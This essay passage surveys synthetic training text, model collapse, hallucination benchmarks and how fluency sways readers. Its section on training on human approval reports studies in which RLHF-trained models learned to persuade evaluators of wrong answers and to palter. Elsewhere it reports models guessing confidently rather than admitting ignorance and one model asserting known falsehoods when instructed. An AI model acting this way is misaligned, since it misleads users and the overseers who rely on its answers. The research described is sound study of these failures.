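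Retrieval could reduce that loss. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose most on rare questions, and even a simple keyword search over Wikipedia helped. Retrieval works only if someone has written the passage and the search finds it.

A shortage of text does limit fluency in the smallest languages. If English is a guide, even a language with a hundredth of Chinese's share of the web should have ample text for grammar. But Bazin and colleagues describe a collection of child-friendly text in more than 45 languages that has only about a million words for each language in its bottom tier. English models trained on that much text scored 58.6 per cent on BLiMP, not far above guessing. Training on a second language may make up some of the difference. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces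 that the 2026 BabyLM contest adds Dutch and Chinese to English, which should show how far the English results carry over.

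## Synthetic text and other substitutes

No single substitute fully replaces new human text. Rewriting web pages helps a model learn more from existing text, and training by reward improves mathematics and programming with very little new text. Rare and recent facts still have to come from someone who knows them. Some researchers also fear that models trained on other models' text will get worse with each generation, though the likelihood depends mostly on whether developers keep human text in the training data.

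### What developers use instead

The cheapest substitute for new text is a reworded version of existing text. A developer gives an existing model a web page, asks for an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a set of questions and answers with the same content, and adds the result to the training set. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each page several times in the style of Wikipedia, with enough randomness that the versions differ. During training, a fixed share of each batch comes from a shuffled mix of originals and rewrites, and the rest comes from originals alone. Training on the same facts in several wordings should make it harder for the new model to memorize any one of them. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the web pages 1,243, so rewriting leaves out some of the page, which may be advertising or detail.

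A model can also write new material from little more than a topic. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) picked random keywords from web pages and had a model with 7 billion parameters write textbook chapters about them, with definitions, examples and exercises. Unlike a rewritten page, a chapter generated this way has no source text to keep it accurate, so it contains only what the model learned in training and whatever it makes up.

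Reinforcement learning depends more on tasks than on prose. For example, a developer can give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer and have it write 16 solutions. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training procedure makes the successful solutions more likely. If four of the 16 are right, the model learns from text that it wrote itself, and the only outside information is the problem and its answer. The developer needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only sometimes, because there is nothing to reinforce when every solution is wrong and little left to learn when every solution is right. The same method works for computer code that a program can test. No comparable check exists for whether an essay is worth reading, so developers use human ratings, which reward whatever raters approve of.

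The remaining substitutes are human text, written by people whom developers pay or who use their products. Paid experts can't write enough prose to matter for pretraining. But a thousand hard problems with reliable answers could be very useful for reinforcement learning, so experts' time is probably better spent writing those.

Users write far more, perhaps trillions of tokens a year, though many of their prompts are private. Some prompts also contain information that no model could have produced. A programmer who pastes in an error message is reporting what happened when the code ran, and a patient may report that the advice they received didn't help.

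### How rare cases disappear

Grossman doubted that text written by models would contain anything real. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to think that it would contain less with each generation of models. The paper describes model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the training text of the next. Nicolas Papernot, a co-author, compared training on model output to photocopying a photocopy. The models lose rare cases early on. Later, their output varies little and hardly resembles the original text.

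An invented example shows how rare content can disappear when models train on synthetic text. Suppose a model trains on 100 sentences about swans, 99 about white swans and one about a black swan. It learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new sentences, each with a 1 per cent chance of being about a black swan. There is a 37 per cent chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of them is about a black swan. If that happens, a second model trained only on the new sentences has no black swans in its training data and can't bring them back. Even if one or two such sentences survive, the next generation could lose them in the same way.

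| Generations of model-written text | Chance that black swans have vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |
| No limit | 99% |

In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, every sentence is eventually about a black swan. Shumailov and colleagues give the general rule that a kind of sentence making up a share $q$ of the original text eventually disappears with probability $1-q$. In the example, drawing a limited number of sentences is enough to cause this loss, even though no model makes a mistake. Real models add errors of their own because they are too small or learn imperfectly.

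The black swan is safer in a larger collection, since 10,000 sentences would include about a hundred mentions of it. But some other fact will appear in only one of those sentences, and it will again have a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first generation. The facts most at risk are therefore the rare ones, which are already the hardest for models to learn. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites earlier work in which repeated recycling removed rare cases rather than reducing everything evenly, and in which models' fluency and factual accuracy diverged. Text recycled this way would fit Grossman's description of empty phrases quite well.

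Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and had it continue every passage in the training set. They then trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process. Given a passage about the builders of English church towers, the original model wrote about churches, with some muddled dates. The ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The program searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random, which favours common wording and may have sped up the decline. When the team kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round, the models lost only a little of their ability to predict real articles.

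How well a model predicts text doesn't show how varied its own output is, however. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran six generations of a somewhat larger model on three tasks: summarizing news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. They measured how varied the output was in its words, sentence structure and meaning. The figures for stories show which kinds of variety declined. Higher numbers mean more variety, but the columns use different scales.

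| Who wrote the stories | Distinct three-word phrases | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| Model trained on people's stories | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Sixth generation | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Most of the loss in phrase variety came before any recycling, when a model trained entirely on human-written stories wrote its own. Recycling caused most of the drop in the variety of sentence structure, which fell to less than half the first model's level. The stories stayed about as varied in meaning but became less coherent. Scientific abstracts lost more of their phrase variety to recycling, and their score fell from 48.3 in the first generation to 29.5 in the sixth. Real abstracts in that collection often end with a link to the project's code, and by the fifth generation one sample abstract was full of links.

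Guo and colleagues tried two remedies on the stories. Adding human stories that had not been used to train earlier models helped only slightly. Removing the fifth of the synthetic stories that a program scored as least grammatical made the decline much worse, because such programs tend to give ordinary sentences higher scores. This suggests that developers who rely on quality filters could worsen the decline, though the evidence comes from one small model trained on little human text after the first generation.

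### When developers keep the human text

Old pages stay on the web after a model is trained, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the training text in each generation and adding to it. They trained very small models on the TinyStories collection of children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. They then trained a new model either on the new collection alone or on it together with all the earlier text. The table gives the loss on the original kind of story.

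| Model | First generation | Fourth, text replaced | Fourth, text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The loss rose when new stories replaced the old ones, but fell slightly when the new stories were added to the old ones. Longer training probably explains some of that fall, because the model takes more steps to read a growing collection. But size alone doesn't explain the difference. The smallest model's loss still rose to 2.18 when it trained on a collection that grew just as fast but contained only synthetic stories.

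Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with a much simpler case, in which each model fits a linear relationship to data. The batch that generation $i$ adds makes up only $1/i$ of the pile, so its random error enters with a weight of $1/i$, and the squared error after $n$ generations is

$$\text{error}_n = \text{error}_1 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

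This sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. If each batch replaces the last, the error instead grows in proportion to the number of generations. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion using a different mathematical model. In that model, training only on synthetic text always ends in collapse, but training on a mixture of real and synthetic text can avoid it if the amount of synthetic text stays below a limit.

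Two details make the experiments with added text less reassuring. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "human" stories in TinyStories, so the test used no human prose. In the same team's experiment with pictures of faces, the models' output still became less varied when the original pictures stayed in the training data. The models continued to generate men and women but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories, and a stable average can hide the loss of rare features like these.

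Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that keeping the human data isn't enough. They too study linear models, and they split the error on real data into three parts:

$$\text{error} \approx B + V + \zeta$$

$B$ and $V$ are the usual errors of learning from limited data. The extra term $\zeta$ comes from the synthetic data. For very large datasets it is roughly $p^2 m$, where $p$ is the synthetic share and $m$ measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real pattern. This term does not shrink as the dataset grows, so beyond some point adding more data does not help, even if only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic. Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with small GPT-2 models on children's stories support the theory.

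"Collapse" here means that error stops falling at some floor, which is milder than output degenerating into nonsense. By the same formula, that floor may be very low. A synthetic share of 1 per cent adds $m/10{,}000$ to the error, while a share of half adds $m/4$, 2,500 times as much. Dohmatob and colleagues also count as synthetic any training data that differ from the test data. Forum posts by real people would qualify if the test consisted of encyclopedia articles. The theory therefore applies to unsuitable data in general, including model-written text.

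Much of the dispute comes from the word "collapse", which has no agreed definition in the field, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) observes. The speed of collapse also matters. For a simple chain like the one with the swans, *Position* (2025) calculates that the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With trillions of tokens, total collapse would then pose "virtually no present threat". The paper adds that how quickly rare cases disappear might matter more, and a large dataset offers much less protection against that. *SIGMA* (2026) found a mild but steady narrowing over 50 generations in a small test, even though every generation restarted from the same base model.

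The source of synthetic text may matter more than its amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, provided all its sources are stable. A developer who uses one fixed model to rewrite human pages comes close to meeting this condition, unlike one who scrapes the web without knowing which pages came from which model or what those models were trained on.

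### How much rewritten text helps

Kang and colleagues tested these fears at a more realistic scale, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With the larger amounts of text, models trained on one part rewritten pages to two parts ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times sooner than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten pages were no faster than those trained only on web text. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30 per cent.

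Generated textbooks did worse, and training on them alone led to a clearly higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did not. Kang and colleagues conclude that textbook-style text behaves much as the theory of model collapse predicts, while rewritten pages show no such damage. They studied only one round of training on synthetic text, so they can't rule out damage after several rounds.

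If the fivefold to tenfold gain held for the largest models, it would postpone a shortage by about two to two and a half years at the recent growth rate of training sets. But rewritten text became less useful as the models grew. Developers who filter their web text would probably gain less, because the comparison used unfiltered text, and rewriting cleans up bad pages. The rewritten text may also have included information that the rewriting model learned from text outside the experiment.

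In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline, the best of four filtered web collections. They had small models rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, tables, lists of frequently asked questions or tutorials. They then trained new 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Training on the best web collection gave an average score of 13.8.

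| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten pages only | Half rewritten, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequent questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

In every format, mixing in any synthetic share from 10 to 90 per cent beat web text alone, and scores peaked at 60 to 80 per cent, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted mostly human text, while Niklaus and colleagues gave models something closer to an exam. A page rewritten as questions and answers looks like an exam, and Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from that resemblance. But scores on two tests of everyday common sense fell below those for web text. On one of them, where the model must give the most likely continuation of an ordinary scene, the table format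 scored 7.7 against 9.3 for the web collection.

Their most useful result for a developer short of text is that low-quality pages can become good training data when rewritten. Training on low-quality pages gave an average score of 8.8, and training on good pages gave 11.8. Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten low-quality ones raised the score to 13.0. Most web text fails the quality cut in Epoch AI's estimate, so a method that made some of it usable would enlarge the stock considerably, though it could not help with pages that have no useful content.

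Niklaus and colleagues also found that more consistent rewriting can produce worse training text. One rewriting model, Qwen 3, followed the instructions for mathematics problems perfectly in a sample of 1,000 texts. Another, SmolLM2, gave complete solutions only 68 per cent of the time, yet its texts trained better models. In a larger sample of 10,000 Qwen texts, 7,619 opened with the same word. The researchers call this "template collapse", and it can happen in a single round of rewriting. Texts from a rewriting model with 1 billion parameters were usually about as useful for training as those from one with 27 billion.

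Other experiments also support keeping human text in the mixture, but their results differ on how much it matters. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found that rewritten text alone did worse than the best original pages, and that a mixture of the two beat filtered web text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), developers gave a pretrained model another 10 billion tokens of real pages, synthetic questions and answers based on the same pages, or both. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, respectively. The developers chose real pages because they gave slightly better results in knowledge and mathematics, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

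### Do models trained on synthetic text know less?

Microsoft's Phi models, small models trained largely on textbook-style synthetic text, are the usual example of models that reason well but have little factual knowledge. According to Kang and colleagues' summary of Microsoft's 2024 report on Phi-4, such text particularly improves reasoning in long training runs, where more web text helps less and less, but it may leave a model less grounded in facts and more prone to hallucinate.

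That trade-off makes sense, because a generated lesson on fractions can take a reader through every step, and another lesson with different numbers is still useful practice. A generated page about a minor poet is useful only if the model that wrote it had learned about the poet. Phi-4's size is a less convincing explanation. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of how much a model can store, its 14 billion parameters have ample room for the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Phi-4 more likely lacks facts because its training text did, although a small model also learns rare facts less readily than a large one.

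Open collections of generated text show a similar weakness. Niklaus and colleagues tested two of them, Cosmopedia and SYNTH. Models trained on these scored 10.3 and 10.0 on 12 tests, lower than models trained on either the best web collection or a selection of good web pages. Rewritten pages did not have this problem. Rewriting pages as frequently asked questions raised scores on a test of school science by 7.9 points over the web collection, presumably because the facts on the original pages survived the rewriting. The Phi pattern therefore applies mainly to synthetic text generated without source pages.

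Synthetic text is no longer confined to small models. The K2 Team used it for a large share of its training data. Developers still disagree about whether training on synthetic text is wise, even within one company. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, but its division Microsoft AI tried to keep such text out of the training data for MAI-Thinking-1.

### Has progress slowed?

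Models improved faster as developers used up the easily collected text, which suggests that the substitutes are not failing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, reports that the best score on the institute's Capabilities Index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI page, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the rate has held.

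The index combines the results of many tests on one scale. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a model scores higher by doing well on tests where other models do poorly. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. The points have no meaning outside the scale, but a steady yearly gain suggests that models keep solving harder problems.

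Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the acceleration. In September 2024, a few months after the turning point, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. Computing power and training methods improved in the same period, and the index can't separate their effects. It also can't show how fast models would have improved with unlimited new text.

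It is even weaker evidence about prose. Most of the tests in the index have answers that a program can mark, such as a number, a multiple-choice option or working code. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning best. A model could gain 15 points by getting better at mathematics and programming while its letters and stories stayed the same or became more alike. The average could also hide a shortage of facts. If text were already the limit, scores on questions about rare and recent facts should level off while scores in mathematics and programming keep rising, but a single index combining them would still show progress.

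## Whether models grow more truthful as they grow more fluent

The best models of 2026 answer far more factual questions correctly than their predecessors did, but when they lack an answer, some still make one up more often than they decline to answer. A model's truthfulness depends on its factual knowledge and on whether it declines to answer when that knowledge is missing. More pretraining seems to improve factual knowledge, while declining depends largely on post-training, which has made some models worse at declining.

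### Larger models that repeated more misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, for example, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. They counted an answer as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" always passed, and they judged separately whether the answer was informative. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 per cent of questions, against 94 per cent for a person with internet access.

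In the researchers' tests, larger models were generally less truthful. In one open family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood when the model gives it because people often write it. Models also make errors because they have learned too little. For example, GPT-3 gave 1241 × 123 as 14,812, when the answer is 152,643. A model that predicts text better should make fewer errors of this kind but repeat more misconceptions.

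Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. But the open family, which they had not used to choose questions, showed the same trend. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on this version. Misconceptions therefore seem to explain most of the result.

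The researchers compared models of different sizes, so the result doesn't show that more text makes a model less truthful. The small models also did better partly because they said little. Larger models gave more informative answers, but even the best one's were both true and informative only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the person. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help more than scaling alone. Models released soon afterwards scored better but remained well behind the person.

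### Wrong answers in place of no answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4, along with Meta's Llama models and the open BLOOM family. The models had to add numbers, solve anagrams, name the largest city near a given place, answer science questions and reorganize information. The researchers worded each task in 15 ways and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant replies are those that refuse or otherwise fail to answer the question.

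Bigger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers. Post-trained models also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided hardly any. To follow this change, Zhou and colleagues calculated how many of a model's failures were wrong answers:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{avoidant}}$$

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, an early model gets 20 right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong. The successor is three times as accurate, but it also makes more false statements. If avoided questions and wrong answers both count as failures, the share of failures that are wrong answers rises from 38 to 95 per cent.

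The researchers compared nine pairs of Llama and BLOOM models to separate the effects of post-training from those of scale. The two models in each pair had the same pretraining, but only one had post-training. The post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. But wrong answers also increased with the amount of computation among models without post-training, so post-training can't fully explain the increase.

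The models kept making these errors on easy questions as well as hard ones, so users could not guard against them by checking only the answers to hard questions. A model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed at "3913 + 92 =". A cautious person would avoid more questions as the difficulty rose, but the models did not.

However, many of the early models' avoidant replies were text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than expressions of caution. Replacing such text with plausible wrong answers makes a model more misleading, but the earlier text wasn't an admission of ignorance. Admissions of ignorance did begin to appear in some post-trained models' replies, but too rarely to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

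The study left out models that reason at length or use tools. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The faults persisted into 2024, but hand-picked examples can't show how common they were.

### Why a fluent model makes things up

Models also invent things that no one has written. In one case, a judge fined two American lawyers $5,000 over a legal filing that cited court cases a model had made up. Kalai and Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a good predictor of text would do this even if its training text contained no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts.

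Suppose, for example, that a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rest of the collection doesn't contain that birthday. By the same reasoning, the next birthday somebody writes about has roughly a 20 per cent chance of being missing from the collection. The share of mentions whose fact appears only once is therefore an estimate of how much the text leaves out.

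A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration, because it lowers the loss. If real text mentions an unfamiliar birthday 20 per cent of the time, a calibrated model will do so too. But it has no information about the date, so it will be right about one time in 365. As a rough formula,

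$$\text{hallucination rate} \gtrsim \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small errors}$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors, extends the argument. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once in the training text, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They also argue that a model that wrote only true sentences could be used to sort true sentences from false ones, since it would give the false ones very low probability. So where the training text gives no way to tell them apart, the model will write some false ones.

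*Innovation* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the 2023 result. True statements must be rare among all possible statements, and statements missing from the training text must be about equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned to add can recognize the right answer to a sum it has never seen.

Even with these assumptions, the result has an error term of about $Kn/|U|$, where $n$ is the number of statements in the text, $|U|$ is the number of possible statements missing from it and $K$ limits how many statements can be true. For birthdays, $|U|/K$ is about 365, so the guarantee disappears once the text contains a few hundred birthdays. For a guarantee that holds for large collections, Kalai and Vempala must also assume that every missing statement is equally likely to appear in future text. The error term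 then shrinks to about one in 365. Real text doesn't meet this assumption, because people write about a new film star's birthday far more often than about a plumber's.

Calibration is the more important condition. A model that gave only birthdays it had seen, and otherwise said "I don't know", would not be calibrated in this sense and could avoid these errors entirely. The theorem therefore describes what pretraining tends to produce, and developers can change that behaviour afterwards.

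A shortage of text would not remove this source of error. New text would supply some of the missing birthdays but would also introduce more people who appear only once.

The 2025 paper argues that developers have not trained models out of guessing because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing never costs anything. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

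$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a test deducts one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam.

OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares the paper's title, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column of the table shows right answers minus wrong answers.

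| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many false statements. The comparison shows that developers can greatly reduce guessing without teaching a model more facts. Tests can't be the only obstacle to this, since developers can choose their own rewards. They may also worry that customers will dislike a chatbot that declines to answer half their questions.

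### What more pretraining did for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. OpenAI scaled it up mainly through pretraining, and it answers without reasoning first, so it is a useful test of whether fluency and truthfulness improve together.

Truthfulness and fluency did improve together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to those of the earlier GPT-4o on 57 to 63 per cent of queries, depending on the type of query, and that conversation with it felt more natural. In one example, a user had just failed a test. GPT-4.5 sympathized briefly and asked whether the user wanted to talk or needed a distraction, while the answer shown for comparison was a six-point list of advice.

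The same announcement gives results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% |

In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison calls the fall in wrong answers since GPT-4o a big improvement. OpenAI (2025) gives similar results in the model's system card, a report on its safety tests. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, accuracy rose from 28 per cent for GPT-4o to 78 per cent for GPT-4.5, and the hallucination rate fell from 52 to 19 per cent.

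GPT-4.5's right and wrong answers on SimpleQA add up to 99.6 per cent of the questions, so it declined to answer about one in 250. It made fewer false statements than GPT-4o because it answered more questions correctly. When it didn't have the right answer, it almost always guessed, as GPT-4o had.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger pretraining run, because OpenAI also changed its post-training methods and used data derived from smaller models. OpenAI ran the tests itself. The reasoning model o1 had nearly the same hallucination rate on PersonQA, at 20 per cent, so methods other than a larger pretraining run can reduce errors.

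OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that two 2025 versions of GPT-5 got 46 and 44 per cent of SimpleQA questions right and had hallucination rates of 49 and 52 per cent. GPT-5's smaller pretraining run may explain why both versions did worse than GPT-4.5 on both measures.

### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second model learns to predict those ratings and supplies the reward. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The language model can then earn a higher reward by sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

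In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions with explanations and to write programs, using a reward that imperfectly reflected whether the work was correct. The models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

The researchers then trained models with a reward for correctness alone, given only when an answer was right or a program passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often found the models' explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. This comparison is strong evidence that the reward makes a difference, because it separates being right from seeming right. It also shows why a company that wants to please its customers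 might hesitate to reward correctness alone.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, covers more than false statements. Its "Bullshit Index" measures indifference to truth, in Frankfurt's sense, by comparing a model's claims with the probabilities it assigns to them. The paper also describes four kinds of bad answer: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, as when an estate agent praises a flat's "original features" without mentioning the damp.

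Liang and colleagues tested models on datasets that included 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants, and found that RLHF made the problem significantly worse. Asking a model to reason step by step also increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. On political subjects, the models relied mostly on weasel words. These findings are directly relevant to Grossman's "empty phrases", but they are less certain than results from factual tests because it is harder to judge whether rhetoric is empty than whether a date is wrong.

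If post-training causes much of the untruthfulness in language models, running out of new text would not fix it. A developer could keep using existing text to train a model to please its raters, and might do this more if pretraining stopped bringing gains. Post-training can also make a model more truthful, as long as developers reward it for admitting what it doesn't know.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

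A single hallucination rate can be misleading because companies define it differently. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than answering partially or declining. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

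Artificial Analysis' original *AA-Omniscience* test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. In the paper that introduced it, only three models had net scores above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the test with 44. A newer edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54.

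The table shows that models reach their scores in different ways. GPT-5.5 was tested on the older edition, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others. Most figures for wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published numbers and are approximate because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
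| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, but it makes more than four times as many false statements as Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the test in the spring of 2026, and it gave a wrong answer to 86 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly. That rate led the newsletter writer karozieminski to observe that the model guesses "in the same tone it uses when it's right".

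A model can also have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the older edition in September, at 1 per cent, but it is a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question it couldn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the newer edition, at 4 per cent. Since its net score is not among the top three, it can't have answered more than about 48 per cent of the questions correctly.

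Knowledge and caution also seem to have different sources. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy because of its size and the computation used to pretrain it. Anthropic's models led on net score because they hallucinated less. A text shortage would therefore be more likely to limit a model's accuracy than its tendency to answer "I don't know".

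A new version of a model can be less cautious than the last, and greater knowledge does not guarantee honesty. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. It also more readily asserts something it knows to be false when instructed to, if the harm seems low.

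Other models have become more cautious or more accurate. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" on hallucination compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarizes the company's results for Mythos Preview on difficult questions in 12 languages. The model answered 12.1 per cent wrongly and said it was unsure about 55.2 per cent. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI reports that its hallucination rate fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Readers can't compare those two figures with the others without knowing which test produced them.

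These results strongly suggest that models have become more truthful as well as more fluent, but they come mostly from short questions with definite answers. The vague reply about the Moon ("fascinating result of its long relationship with the Earth") would count as no answer on such a test. In a long report or a letter, where nobody has a list of correct answers, a similar sentence could pass unnoticed.

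## Whether readers mistake good prose for good content

Readers take smooth prose and a confident tone as signs of truth. But a large number of specific claims sways them more, and false claims seem to persuade them about as well as true ones. If so, the vague answer about the Moon's "long relationship with the Earth" is less worrying than the confident answer that the Moon does not rotate.

### Ease of reading

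Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes something in, which depends on the page and the reader as well as the wording. To test whether it affects belief, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half of them about obscure cities. Some were in colours that were easy to read on a white background (red and blue), and others were in colours that were harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the easily readable statements true more often than chance, but not the others. The colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, so ease of reading itself must have made the students more likely to believe it.

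The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. If you drew one rating of an easy statement and one of a hard statement at random, the easy one would be higher about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no effect. Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 review of 70 studies found a larger effect for repetition. Having encountered a statement before had an effect of 0.49, or about 64 per cent on the same comparison. A propagandist who uses a model to post one claim in a thousand places may therefore gain more from the number of posts than from the quality of each.

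Other psychologists have found the same kind of effect with contrast and typeface, but they have also found that people can unlearn it. *Reversing the Truth Effect* argues that people rely on ease because, in their experience, statements that come easily are more often true. In one experiment, participants were trained with ease linked to falsehood, and they then judged easy statements less likely to be true. They learned this link from colours, but also applied it to statements that felt easy because they had seen them before. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the link harder to teach when the ease came from repetition.

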